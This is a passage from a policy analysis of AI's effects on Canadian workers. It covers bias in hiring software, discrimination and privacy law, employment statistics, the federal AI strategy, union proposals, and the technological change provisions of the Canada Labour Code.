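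Even small biases in hiring software are a reason to worry, because many employers can use the same model. An applicant who meets a prejudiced recruiter at one company may meet a fair one at the next, but if both companies rent the same model, the second will probably reject her for the same reason as the first. Bias in a shared model should also be easier to fix than prejudice among recruiters, because one correction by the developer would reach every customer.

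The usual safeguard is to let a person make the final choice. Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) by having 528 people choose between candidates for 16 occupations, using résumés of controlled quality and recommendations from a simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or the AI was unbiased, but when the AI was biased, they chose candidates from the group it favoured up to 90% of the time.

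The participants had no job to fill and would never work with the person they chose, so real managers might be more careful, though they might also have less time for each decision. Still, the result casts doubt on any law that relies on a human reviewer who sees only the software's recommendation, and it supports California's requirement for information from outside the system.

Both studies used or imitated AI from around 2024. Developers have released much better models since then, and these may have different biases, so an employer can't rely on a test of a model it has since replaced.

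### Why rejected applicants can rarely prove discrimination

The Canadian Human Rights Act already prohibits discrimination through software at federally regulated employers, although it dates from 1977 and doesn't mention software. Complainants must show that they have a characteristic the Act protects, that the employer treated them adversely, and that the characteristic was a factor. They don't have to show that anyone intended to discriminate. The employer can then defend its practice by showing that the job really requires it and that accommodating the person would cause undue hardship.

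Employers have lost cases about biased screening tools before, and a biased résumé filter is legally very similar to the test in one of those cases. In the early 1980s, women held under 1% of the blue-collar jobs at Canadian National Railway in the region around Montreal, partly because a mechanical aptitude test screened them out of entry-level jobs that didn't need the aptitude. A human rights tribunal ordered the company to stop using the test for those jobs and to fill a quarter of new openings with women until they held 13% of the blue-collar jobs. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 1987.

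The case also suggests how much work a discrimination complaint takes. A women's organization brought it, not a lone applicant, and the final ruling took about eight years. Applicants at CN at least knew they had taken a test, while someone who uploads a résumé to a bank's website today may not know that software rejected it.

Even if a rejected woman suspects discrimination, and the law protects her from it, she lacks the evidence to prove it. In the example above, the software and the final cut rejected 880 women. If women had been selected at the men's rate, 60 more would have got through, so a typical rejected woman has about a 7% chance of being one of those 60. To make a case, she needs to know either the selection rates or the rule about gaps, and the employer has both. If she had a gap herself and learned about the rule, her case would be quite strong, but she normally has only a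 year to complain.

Outsiders can't calculate selection rates from public data. Under the Employment Equity Act, larger federally regulated employers have to report how many women, Indigenous people, people with disabilities and members of visible minorities they hire, but they don't report how many applied.

Bill C-36 would help a little. The applicant would learn that the bank used an automated system and could ask why it rejected her. If the bank admitted that the gap counted against her, she would have her evidence. But if the bank told her only that she scored 41 out of 100 for "career stability", she still wouldn't know how men had scored. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) explains that the new privacy commissioner could demand records and enter workplaces, but the commissioner would be investigating privacy, not bias.

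Canadian Human Rights Commission chief commissioner Charlotte-Anne Malischewski and the commissioners for accessibility and pay equity responded to the AI for All strategy in a joint statement in June. They welcomed the strategy's ambitions but singled out employment as a high-risk area that needs strong oversight. They wanted employers to carry out a human rights impact assessment before deploying an AI system, and they wanted effective redress for people whom AI harms, as reported in Canadian HR Reporter's *Human rights, labour advocates raise concerns about ‘AI for All’ strategy*.

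The Commission is right about the timing. An employer that knew its applicants' gender could find the gap between 18% and 12% in an afternoon, while an applicant might never find it. The statement leaves open who would check the assessments and what would happen to an employer that failed one. An assessment wouldn't do much if the employer wrote and graded it and nobody else reviewed it.

Testing for bias also conflicts with privacy. The employer has to know applicants' gender, ethnicity or disabilities, and C-36 would treat much of that information as sensitive. Collecting less data protects people from surveillance but makes discrimination harder to find. Employers could avoid most of this conflict by asking applicants to volunteer the information, keeping it from recruiters and using it only in totals. They already do something similar for employment equity reports.

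### Provincial rules in Ontario and Quebec

For most workers, the relevant rules are provincial. Ontario focuses on disclosure, while Quebec gives people rights they can use after a decision.

| Rule | What the employer must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario, electronic monitoring (since 2022) | With 25 or more employees, have a written policy on whether, how and why it monitors them | Any limit on the monitoring |
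| Ontario, job postings (since January 2026) | With 25 or more employees, state in a public posting that it uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants | Any explanation, and any test for bias |
| Quebec, automated decisions (since 2023) | Tell people that software made the decision, and on request give the reasons and main factors | Decisions in which a person took a real part |
| Bill C-36, automated decisions (proposed) | Disclose the use of the system, explain decisions on request and accept written representations | Any test for bias |

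Ontario's monitoring law requires little of employers. An employer could comply by stating in a written policy that it records every keystroke and photographs each employee every five minutes. The law states that it doesn't limit how employers use the information. An employee can complain to the labour ministry about not receiving a copy of the policy, but not about what is in it. The law does give unions something to bargain over, and some employers may have dropped practices they would have been embarrassed to write down.

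The rule on job postings solves the applicant's first problem, finding out that software was involved. But once many postings carry the same sentence about AI, applicants will probably stop noticing it, and those who do notice can do little except not apply. The rule also covers only public postings, so an employee who seeks a promotion through an internal competition may never hear about the software. It doesn't bind federally regulated employers either, so a bank in Toronto doesn't have to tell applicants about its screening software, although a grocery chain there does.

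Quebec's law goes further by letting a rejected applicant learn the main factors behind the decision, which in the example would reveal the rule about gaps. C-36 would also cover decisions in which a person took part, but only in federally regulated workplaces.

Quebec is also stricter on biometrics. An employer that wants to verify identity by fingerprint or face must notify the province's privacy regulator, get express consent and offer another method. In 2024 the regulator ordered the printing company Transcontinental to stop using facial recognition to control access to a plant, because the company hadn't shown that it needed anything so intrusive. Quebec's rules come close to what CUPE wants from Ottawa, but they aren't a complete ban, and an airport could probably still justify checking irises.

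## Job security

In its June statement, the Canadian Labour Congress (CLC) mentioned concerns about job security but did not explain what it meant by that. Suppose an insurer with 30 claims clerks buys AI software that reads and sorts claims. Any of these could follow:

- The insurer lays off some of the clerks.
- It lays off nobody but stops replacing clerks who leave, so people looking for a first job find fewer openings.
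- Every clerk stays but has to get through more claims a day, or spends all day on the complicated ones.
- A clerk who loses her job goes months without a wage before finding another.

The June statement does not mention layoffs, faster work or lost income. The texts that CLC delegates adopted in May address the first two by opposing the use of AI to replace workers and calling for limits on work intensification. The CLC came closest to addressing lost income in 2023, when Chris Roberts told MPs that workers wanted "access to training and labour adjustment", according to openparliament.ca. Labour adjustment usually means help for people moving between jobs.

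None of the CLC's AI demands deals with openings for people who don't have a job yet, perhaps because unions represent people who are already employed. The omission is important because the evidence that AI is affecting Canadian jobs, though thin, is mostly about hiring.

### Why exposure does not predict job loss

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), repeats an estimate that about 60% of Canadian workers are in occupations highly exposed to AI. The estimate ranks occupations by exposure and does not forecast mass unemployment.

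To build the ranking, experts rate how well AI can imitate human abilities such as writing, reasoning and memorizing. Researchers combine these ratings with an American database that records how much each occupation relies on each ability. They also score how well AI could assist workers in each occupation, giving higher scores to work done face to face or where a mistake could hurt someone. An occupation counts as highly exposed if its exposure score is above the median for all occupations.

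Occupations count as "highly exposed" if they rank in the top half for exposure to AI, so about half of occupations always qualify. The 60% figure means that these occupations employ 60% of workers. If AI became twice as capable tomorrow and the ranking stayed the same, the figure would still be 60%. About half of that 60% work in occupations where AI is more likely to help them than replace them.

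The Bank of Canada uses a different index, which takes ethics and regulation into account. It puts nurses and teachers among the least exposed workers, while Mehdi and Frenette put them in the highly exposed group that AI is likely to help. Both indexes rank data entry clerks as highly exposed.

Even a perfect exposure score would not predict layoffs, because it leaves out demand. Suppose the insurer's 30 clerks each handle 20 claims a day, or 600 in total, and the software lets each clerk handle 30. The insurer then needs only 20 clerks if it still gets 600 claims a day, but all 30 if faster service attracts enough customers to bring in 900. The clerks' exposure is the same in both cases. Employers may also keep people in jobs that AI could do because replacing them would be expensive, illegal or disruptive.

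Exposure scores also go out of date. The index behind the 60% figure dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and AI can now do far more than it could then. For the same reason, the small effects researchers have found so far are weak evidence about the next few years.

### Layoffs

Statistics Canada has asked businesses whether AI changed how many people they employ. BetaKit's *StatsCan finds AI adoption has doubled in businesses* reports the figures on added staff, and Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has the newest figure on AI use.

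| | Spring 2024 | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI to produce goods or services in the past year | 6.1% | 12.2% | 19.2% |
| Of those, share that cut staff because of AI | about 6% | about 6% | not given in the analysis |
| Of those, share that added staff because of AI | 8.8% | 4.3% | not given in the analysis |

Nearly 90% of the businesses using AI in 2025 reported no change in staffing. But the share of all businesses that cut staff because of AI rose from about 0.4% to 0.7%, since the share using AI doubled. Among AI users, more businesses cut staff than added it in 2025, the reverse of 2024.

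*Is Canadian labour ready for the AI invasion*, an article by a retired Unifor strategist for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, gives more alarming figures. It reports that 6% of adopting firms cut jobs in 2024 and that the share expecting job losses had "jumped" to 12% by mid-2025. But this compares cuts some firms had made with cuts others expected to make, and the share that had actually cut staff hadn't risen. The 12% probably comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025).

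These figures count businesses rather than lost jobs, so a bank that cuts 2,000 people counts the same as a bakery that cuts one. They also rely on employers' own explanations. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, Telus has cut 11,000 Canadian jobs since 2023 and Bell about 8,000. The companies cite new customer service models and efficiency, while their unions blame technology. Both explanations could be true, since a "new customer service model" might be a chatbot. A company whose union contract restricts layoffs due to technology has a reason not to mention AI. AI companies have the opposite incentive, and the writer Cory Doctorow argues that they exaggerate how many workers AI can replace to attract investors.

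Broader data show no wave of layoffs. The layoff rate, which counts layoffs whatever the stated reason, has been low and fairly stable for several years, according to the Bank of Canada's May 2026 speech *Canada’s labour market*. Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* calls AI layoffs in Canada "largely non-existent" so far.

Canada is about to lose its main source of figures on this. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada has run its last business conditions survey, which found that 52.7% of businesses still had no plans to use AI. A new program, TechStat, will start publishing business data in 2027. If its questions about job cuts are different, nobody will be able to tell whether the 6% rate has risen.

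### Fewer openings

Unemployment rose from about 5% in early 2023 to 6.9% in April 2026 even though layoffs did not. The Bank of Canada attributes this to weak hiring, with unemployed people finding it much harder to get a job than in 2022.

AI may be part of the reason. In a separate analysis, economists at the Bank of Canada used individual Labour Force Survey records to compare workers in occupations with different exposure scores. In 2015–19, an unemployed worker from a fully exposed occupation would have been 2.2 percentage points less likely to find a job than one from an occupation with no exposure. By 2025, the gap was 13.9 points. No real occupation is at either extreme, but for two workers half the scale apart, the gap would have grown by about 6 points. Workers lost or left their jobs at almost the same rate whatever their exposure.

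This is the best Canadian evidence that AI is affecting jobs, but the economists compared 2025 with the years before the pandemic, so the gap could have opened at any time in between. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, postings for occupations more exposed to AI are still weak compared with before the pandemic, but have moved much like other postings since mid-2023. If the same is true of people's chances of finding work, much of the gap opened before most employers had tried AI. The economists also caution that the pandemic, immigration and changes in trade affected hiring.

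Other comparisons show small differences or none. Mehdi and Frenette found that between November 2022 and December 2025, employment in the occupations that AI seems most able to replace grew by about 10% for men and 5% for women, roughly in line with other jobs. TD Economics, the research group of a large bank, found that employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 3.5% in the three years to April 2026, compared with 5.5% overall. This slower growth might be an early effect of AI or just noise.

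#### Young workers

The number of employees aged 15 to 29 rose by about 5% between November 2022 and December 2025, according to Mehdi and Frenette, while the population of that age grew by about 9%. But young people did about as badly in jobs with little exposure to AI as in jobs with a lot, and AI is hard to blame for a shortage of kitchen and construction jobs.

Programming is an exception. The number of people aged 30 to 49 in coding-intensive jobs grew by almost 30% over the same period, while the number under 30 did not grow. There were twice as many older coders as younger ones at the start and three times as many at the end, while the ratio between the two age groups hardly changed in the rest of the economy. This fits the theory that AI now does the simple programming that employers used to give to beginners. It would also fit a slowdown after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, if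 companies had stopped recruiting graduates but kept their existing staff.

The rise in unemployment among young Canadians in general has explanations other than AI. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards' *The Weakest Link* points to the rapid growth in temporary residents after the pandemic, many of whom competed with young Canadians for the same jobs. It also finds that youth unemployment rose unusually sharply in Canada compared with other advanced economies. Young people in those countries also compete with AI, so the extra rise in Canada probably has a mostly Canadian cause. Statistics Canada has found little evidence that AI is behind the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

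Business groups also take seriously the possibility that AI could reduce entry-level jobs. The Business Data Lab (2026), the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's research group, wrote in August that AI wasn't replacing workers but might be changing "the first rung of the career ladder" in some sectors. Signal49 Research has found that employers adopting AI are more likely to reduce junior roles. The government's AI strategy also lists "entry-level roles shrinking" as a barrier, which is more specific than what the CLC says on this point.

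In the newest figures, for November 2026, the unemployment rate among people aged 15 to 24 was almost the same as a year earlier, although many more businesses were using AI. The rate was 13.3% at the end of 2025 and 14.1% in February 2026, according to CTV News' *Youth unemployment on the rise amid worsening labour conditions*, and 13.4% in November, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026). It differs widely between groups, which matters for the CLC's concern about marginalized workers. Among Black youth, for example, it was 23.2% in February.

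#### The November budget

In its budget of 5 November 2026, the federal government said the labour market had improved over the past year. The next day, Statistics Canada reported that the country had lost 4,700 jobs in October and that unemployment had risen to 6.7% (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canada lost 4,700 jobs in October as unemployment rate climbs to 6.7%*). Unemployment fell to 6.4% in November, but Statistics Canada attributed the fall to fewer people looking for work. The October losses don't refute the government's claim, because one month's figures are weak evidence about a year-long trend.

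Two days before the budget, the Canadian Labour Congress accused ministers of using concerns about labour disruptions to justify new powers to end legal strikes.

### What the government means by "pro-worker"

The Government of Canada promises a "pro-worker approach to industrial AI", meaning technology designed to "augment human expertise rather than displace it". But design alone does not protect jobs. The insurer's software augments the clerks, since each of them can now do 50% more. Whether ten of them lose their jobs depends on how many claims come in and what the insurer decides to do, and the strategy places no duty on the insurer.

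AI that augments workers' jobs can also make those jobs worse. The government's example is Maya HTT, a Quebec company whose 200 or so AI deployments increased the throughput of production lines by an average of 17%, with more than 1,000 jobs "created and maintained". Throughput can rise because lines break down less often, which is good for everyone, or because people have to work faster. The government doesn't explain which happened. It also doesn't separate the jobs created from those maintained, so anywhere from a handful to nearly all of them could be new.

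#### The OECD survey

The government's main evidence is the OECD survey in which 80% of workers using AI said it had improved their performance. The OECD conducted the survey in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and questioned about 5,300 manufacturing and finance workers in Canada, the United States, Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and Austria.

The OECD survey is good evidence that many people liked the AI tools of that time, but it says little about job security because it covered only people who still had jobs and would have missed anyone AI had put out of work. Even so, about three in five of the workers surveyed worried that they would lose their jobs to AI within ten years. The government leaves out this finding when it cites the survey.

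The government also writes that AI users were "four times more likely" to report gains in things like job satisfaction and health, but doesn't say who they were compared with. It is probably comparing users who thought AI had improved these things with users who thought it had made them worse. Readers could easily think it is comparing users with people who don't use AI, which would be much stronger evidence.

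#### The 250,000 jobs

The government's projection of 250,000 jobs by 2031 is hard to check, partly because the strategy describes them in one place as new jobs created "through the adoption of AI" and in another as "AI-relevant" jobs. An accountant whose new job involves a chatbot might count under the second description but not the first. The government doesn't explain in either passage how it arrived at the number.

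The projected 250,000 jobs would be a small addition to the whole economy but a large one to the AI industry. Canada has about 21.1 million jobs, so the total would rise by 1.2%. The economy added that many jobs about every eight months, on average, over the three years to April 2026. However, the government counts only 150,000 jobs directly associated with AI today. If the new jobs were of that kind, the number would have to grow to 400,000 in five years. A looser definition of which jobs count would make the target easier to meet but less useful for judging job security.

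Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, estimated in January 2026 that AI could leave employment in 2030 up to 555,000 jobs lower than it would otherwise be, a difference equal to about 2.6% of current employment. Federal officials told reporters that they did not contest this estimate, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. The government's projection of 250,000 new jobs could still be right, because AI could destroy many more jobs than it creates. Since the government published that projection and accepts the Signal49 estimate, it should also publish a net figure.

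In a May survey of Canadians by the polling firm Angus Reid, 45% expected AI to cause a significant loss of jobs and 3% expected a significant increase. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives supports this scepticism by pointing out that a huge data centre planned by Bell in Saskatchewan would have only 80 permanent jobs. That is a good argument against expecting many jobs from data centres, but the government expects the jobs to come from businesses using AI.

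The economist Rosalie Wyonch (2026) makes a better case for optimism in *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?*, a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute. She argues that every earlier wave of technology left living standards higher and that Canada's real risk is adapting too slowly. If Canadian firms fall behind foreign competitors, their workers could lose their jobs anyway. But average living standards can rise even if many people lose good jobs. Mehdi and Frenette note that exposed jobs are more likely than others to be well paid, permanent and covered by a pension, so people who lose them may have trouble finding anything as good.

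### Training, placements and tracking

Most of the strategy's workforce measures are for people at the start of their careers. The Government of Canada promises:

- free entry-level AI training for everyone, including material that will reach a million post-secondary students;
- AI agents for all post-secondary students;
- up to 90,000 "AI-related job opportunities" by 2031, half of them student work placements and summer jobs;
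- $30 million for coding and digital skills lessons from kindergarten to grade 12;
- $50 million over five years to add AI matching to the national Job Bank.

The placements are the most relevant measure for people who can't find a first job, since employers tend to want experience that beginners don't have. They average about 18,000 a year over five years. But many will last only a summer or a school term, and some employers would have hired a student anyway. The government could find out how much the placements help by checking how many participants have permanent jobs a year later.

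The strategy offers much less to a 45-year-old claims clerk. The government will "assess" the training available to mid-career workers, aiming to expand employer-led programs nationwide. It will also extend AI literacy courses in the female-dominated sectors most exposed to early disruption, which partly addresses the CLC's concern about women. One existing project, for Canadian energy workers, has $9 million in federal funding to train nearly 5,000 people, or about $1,800 each. That might pay for a decent short course on using AI at work, but not for retraining in a new occupation.

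The government also promises to track AI's effects on the labour market through Statistics Canada, so the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives is wrong to say that the strategy doesn't even propose to monitor the consequences for employment. But the government had already announced both the tracking program and the Job Bank money in its 2025 budget, and it hasn't said what it would do if the data showed heavy job losses.

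Tracking AI use among workers is as important as tracking it among businesses. Between September 2024 and July 2025, 22% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, nearly twice the share of businesses that reported using AI, according to Statistics Canada. Part of the difference may be that a survey of businesses counts each large employer only once. But some people are surely using chatbots without their employer's involvement, and a survey of businesses would miss any effect on their workload.

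### What unions want instead

Unions have proposed three stronger remedies, each of which would help different people: requiring employers to retrain workers displaced by AI, requiring job guarantees from companies that take public money, and improving Employment Insurance (EI).

#### A duty to retrain

The economic case for a duty to retrain is partly that employers don't bear the full cost of dismissing workers. If the insurer dismisses ten clerks, it keeps the savings, while the clerks and the public pay most of the cost of finding them new work. Employers also tend to provide too little general training because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. According to Statistics Canada, only 32% of businesses using AI had trained existing employees in it. The figure was 68% among businesses with at least 100 employees and 24% among those with fewer than five.

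A retraining duty probably wouldn't stop much useful automation. If an insurer saves $50,000 a year by replacing a clerk and spends $15,000 to retrain her, it recovers the cost in under four months. The duty would mainly discourage automation that barely saves money, and losing that would do the economy little harm.

The harder problem is deciding whom AI has displaced. Telus and Bell already attribute their cuts to other causes, and an employer could avoid the duty by waiting for people to quit. A duty covering every layoff for lack of work would be easier to enforce but would also apply to companies that are losing money. It could also make employers more reluctant to hire permanent staff, which would hurt people already struggling to get hired.

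Retraining works only moderately well. In 2018, the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programs, including training. The average effect on employment was close to zero in the first year and larger after two or three years. Training can be worthwhile, but a displaced clerk needs an income in the meantime.

#### Job conditions on public money

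Some unions want companies that receive public money not to cut jobs. The argument is that taxpayers shouldn't pay for their own layoffs. The government has leverage because it is offering $500 million in financing through the Business Development Bank of Canada alone to help businesses adopt AI. A condition on that money would apply only to companies that take it.

But a flat ban on job cuts could backfire. Suppose a manufacturer with 200 employees borrows money for AI software and then loses a third of its orders to American tariffs. It would have to keep people it has no work for, or repay the loan when it is short of cash. Careful companies would foresee this and not apply. Companies planning big cuts would pay for the software themselves, so the condition might protect few jobs.

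Conditions are also hard to enforce. In October 2025, the carmaker Stellantis announced that it would move production planned for its plant in Brampton, Ontario, to Illinois, despite commitments it had made in return for public money. The federal government threatened to sue, but that doesn't provide work for anyone in Brampton. A better condition might require a company to repay part of the money for each job it cuts, except when the cuts result from a fall in sales. The government would lose some leverage, but the company would know in advance how much it would have to repay.

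#### Employment Insurance

CUPE complained that the strategy did nothing to strengthen income support for people who lose their jobs to AI. EI pays most claimants 55% of their insured earnings, up to $729 a week in 2026. A clerk who earned $60,000 a year gets about $635 a week. An accountant who earned $90,000 gets the maximum, which is only 42% of her old pay. Because the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be better paid, the cap would affect many of the people AI displaces.

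The big advantage of raising the cap over the other two remedies is that nobody has to prove that AI caused the layoff. Better benefits also give people time to look for a job that uses their skills instead of taking the first one available. The main objection is that people tend to stay unemployed somewhat longer when benefits are more generous. Higher benefits would also mean higher premiums, and employers pay 1.4 times what their workers do, so hiring people would become slightly more expensive relative to buying software.

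These costs would probably be modest if the government raised the cap without changing how long benefits last. Of the three, EI reform seems the most useful for workers who lose their jobs to AI and the easiest for Ottawa to deliver, because EI is a federal program that also covers workers under provincial labour law, such as the clerk at a private insurer.

It would not help a graduate who can't find a first job. To qualify for regular benefits, a worker generally needs between 420 and 700 hours of insured work in the past year, depending on local unemployment, and someone who has never been hired has none. A duty to retrain wouldn't help her either. Of the measures the government and the unions have proposed, the placements come closest to addressing her problem.

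## A role for unions in decisions about AI

In its June statement, the Canadian Labour Congress (CLC) asked for a greater role for unions in shaping how AI is used, but it did not say how large a role. An employer could meet that request by notifying the union about a new system, or by agreeing not to use any new system without the union's approval. In its 2023 brief, the CLC argued that workers encounter AI in how their jobs are designed, staffed and supervised, as well as when they use it as consumers. That is a good reason to give unions some role, but it doesn't establish how large the role should be.

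### From being told to having a veto

Unions can take part in these decisions to four degrees, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Information.** The employer tells the union what it plans to do, then does it.
2. **Consultation.** The employer asks for the union's views and considers them, but decides alone.
3. **Bargaining over effects.** The employer still decides whether to adopt the system, but has to negotiate over what happens to the people it affects.
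4. **Agreement.** The employer can't use the system until the union accepts it or an outside body settles the disagreement.

In the case of the call-centre software that mishears one agent's accent, an employer that only informs agents would tell them that scoring starts in May. If the employer consults the union, the union can point out the problem with accents, but the employer can ignore it. Bargaining over the software's effects might produce a rule against disciplining anyone because of a score alone. If the employer needed the union's agreement, it would probably have to fix the software first.

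| Degree | What unions have asked for | What the law or the government offers |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Notice whenever an Ontario hospital expects to use AI | Disclosure to individual employees and applicants under Bill C-36, if it passes |
| Consultation | The CLC's 2023 "right to know" proposal; CUPE's request for consultation before employers introduce AI | The AI and Labour Advisory Council, on government policy only |
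| Bargaining over effects | CUPE's request for negotiation when AI affects jobs, and for negotiated retraining | The technological change provisions of the Canada Labour Code |
| Agreement | Possibly the CLC's convention resolution | Nothing |

The resolution says the use of AI must be "subject to collective bargaining", which leaves the degree of union involvement unclear. It could mean employers need an agreement with the union before using AI, or only that unions may raise AI in contract talks, which they already can. For AI in the federal public service, PIPSC wants two degrees of involvement, the right to be consulted and the right to negotiate.

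Some workers abroad have the strongest kind of role, the right to withhold consent to new technology. A German employer needs the agreement of its works council, a body that employees elect, before it installs technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a similar right in their 2018 contract, which barred new semi-automated equipment until the union and the employers had agreed on staffing and worker protections.

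Many Canadian workers lack even the weakest form of involvement, which is being told how AI affects their work. CUPE's *Submission to Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026) cites a Quebec survey in which more than 60% of respondents said they lacked information on how AI tools influenced their tasks or evaluations.

### The technological change provisions

The only federal rules that give unions bargaining rights over new technology date from 1972 and grew out of a 1964 railway dispute. Canadian National planned to run trains straight through Nakina, Ontario, and Wainwright, Alberta, two small railway towns where crews had always changed over. Crews called in sick in protest. Samuel Freedman, the judge appointed by the government to investigate, concluded that the company should have to negotiate such changes instead of imposing them in the middle of a contract. Parliament adopted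 a milder version of his idea in the 1972 rules.

The rules are in sections 51 to 55 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985). They work like this:

1. The employer plans a technological change. This has two parts: introducing "equipment or material of a different nature or kind" from what it used before, and a change in how it carries on the business that is directly related to that equipment or material.
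2. If the change is likely to affect the terms and conditions or job security of a "significant number" of the employees under a collective agreement, the employer must notify the union in writing at least 120 days ahead. It has to describe the change, give the date, estimate how many employees it will affect and of what type, and explain the likely effect on them. If the union asks, the employer must also provide a detailed description, its reasons, and the names of the employees it will affect first.
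3. The union has 30 days from receiving the notice to ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board for permission to reopen the contract. The board may grant it if the change is likely to affect a significant number of employees "substantially and adversely".
4. Once the union applies, the employer can't make the change until the board refuses permission or, if the board grants it, until bargaining has run its course.

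The union can use the negotiations to revise or add clauses on job security and working conditions. Because the stated purpose is to help employees adjust, this is bargaining over effects.

The freeze delays a change but doesn't let the union veto it. If the two sides can't agree, the employer may proceed after the usual conciliation steps. Once one side declares a dispute, the minister has up to 15 days to appoint a conciliator, who has 60 days, and a 21-day cooling-off period follows. If the board took until day 90 to grant permission and the union declared a dispute on day 110, the employer could go ahead on about day 206, or 12 weeks later than it had planned.

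By then the union has gained the right to strike over the new technology in the middle of its contract, which is more valuable than the 12 weeks. The Code normally bans strikes while a collective agreement is in force, but it makes an exception for this kind of bargaining, provided the union holds a strike vote and gives 72 hours' notice. An employer therefore has a good reason to offer a decent retraining package before the union can strike.

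If an employer skips the notice, the union can complain to the board within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about the failure. The board can halt the change for up to 120 days and order the employer to take back displaced workers and cover their lost pay. If it finds a breach, the board must also let the union bargain, so the employer can't argue at the permission stage that the change isn't bad enough to justify reopening the contract.

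#### The exemptions

An employer can avoid these duties in three ways.

The employer can give the notice before regular contract talks open, or before signing if the contract is the union's first. This is reasonable, since the union can then bargain over the technology in those talks and eventually strike. The notice still has to include a date and the approximate number of employees, so a vague announcement that AI is coming to customer service probably wouldn't be enough.

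The duties also don't apply if the collective agreement already has a procedure for negotiating and finally settling such matters during its term. That procedure may serve the union better than the Code does, because its result is final.

The third exemption is weaker. The union and the employer can agree that the provisions don't apply, as long as the contract includes something intended to help employees adjust, but the Code sets no minimum for that help. A union that accepted a minimal retraining clause years ago in return for a raise may have given up its rights over AI.

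#### Five software updates in a call centre

A telecom company has 400 unionized call-centre agents. It already uses software that directs calls to them, and the supplier adds AI to that software in stages:

- In January the software starts transcribing calls.
- In April it starts suggesting answers to agents.
- In July it starts scoring every call.
- In October a chatbot takes over password resets, which are 6% of the work.
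- In February the chatbot takes over billing questions, another 14%.

The company now needs 320 agents. About ten leave every month anyway, so it stops replacing them and reaches its target in eight months without laying anyone off.

If the company had bought a new system and announced that it would take over all these calls on 1 September, with 80 layoffs, the union would have an excellent case, because the technology would be new, the date would be clear, and one job in five would disappear. The gradual change would leave the call centre with the same number of agents as the layoffs would, but the union would struggle at almost every step of its case.

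The first problem is the definition, which refers to equipment and material but not software. Even if software counts as equipment, the company can say it is using a newer version of the same product. The union could fairly answer that a program that talks to customers is different in kind from one that directs calls. That argument is strong for the October update but weak for the January one.

The next difficulty is whether the changes affect enough workers. The October update removes the work of about 24 of the 400 agents, and none of them loses a job. The Code doesn't specify whether 24 is a significant number, although it lets the cabinet set a threshold by regulation. The July scoring affects all 400, so it may be the union's best case. But the union would have to show that constant scoring changes the terms and conditions of employment, and the company will say it is only a new way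 for supervisors to do what they always did.

The 30-day time limit would also be a problem for the union. To show that the effects are large, the union wants the board to treat the five updates as a single change. But it arguably should have known about that change in January, in which case its 30 days ran out long ago. If it treats each update separately to meet the deadline, the effects of each will look small.

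Parliament could fix most of this with a short amendment that defines technological change to include new uses of software. The amendment could also count all related changes within, say, 12 months together, and start the union's deadline from the latest one. The company would then have to give notice before the software started scoring or replacing agents, but not every time the supplier fixed a bug.

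#### Workers outside the provisions

The provisions depend on a collective agreement, so they don't help non-unionized employees, including most bank staff. They also don't cover federal public servants, who bargain under a different statute.

Some of these workers have a weaker right under the health and safety part of the Code. A workplace with 20 or more employees generally needs a health and safety committee, and at least half its members must be employees who aren't managers. The committee takes part in planning changes that might affect health or safety, including changes to work processes. If software sets a pace that could make people ill, a bank's committee has grounds to discuss it before the bank introduces it, whether or not the workers have a union.

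Employers may resist this. In its submission, CUPE complains that federally regulated employers, especially airlines, treat fatigue as a scheduling issue so that they can refuse to discuss it with these committees or share data on it. An employer could avoid discussing a scoring system in the same way, by calling it a performance issue.

### The 2026 review of the Code

The federal government had a good opportunity to update the provisions in spring 2026, when it reviewed the Code. The section on AI and automation in its consultation document, *Building Canada Strong for All* (Government of Canada, 2026), has four questions, all about training: how affected workers get it now, what barriers they face, how retraining could help, and whether training programs "enhance collective bargaining". The topic came from an inquiry into West Coast port disputes, which had recommended training for longshore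 workers displaced by automation. AI also appears in a separate question on workplace hazards. None of the listed measures was about sections 51 to 55, though a final catch-all question invited comments on outdated provisions.

The CLC made its submission in late May. Its press release about the submission, *CLC warns Labour Code review cannot weaken bargaining rights* (2026), makes its request on AI in a single phrase, "safeguards around AI and workplace surveillance", at the end of a list that starts with wage theft. The submission concentrates on ministers' use of section 107 to end strikes. The CLC also complained that the government had given people only weeks to answer more than 60 questions.

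In June the Canadian Labour Congress said unions also wanted changes to the Code that would give workers in federally regulated workplaces a voice in decisions about AI, which could mean anything from being consulted to having a veto.

CUPE, which has over 35,000 members in federally regulated workplaces, was more specific. It objected that a question about training in a broad and hurried consultation couldn't cover the subject adequately. In answer to the question about collective bargaining, it proposed amending section 52 to require employers to negotiate training and retraining whenever technological change, including AI, will eliminate or restructure jobs. This would be an improvement, because a union now has to persuade the board that the harm is substantial before it can bargain at all. But section 51 defines technological change, so if Parliament amended only section 52, the company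 with five software updates could still say that no such change had taken place.

CUPE also asked the government to bring back sectoral partnership tables, which would identify the training needed by workers in occupations at risk of automation. It also wanted unions to have a say in training funded through Employment Insurance. Both measures would help workers who have no collective agreement to reopen.

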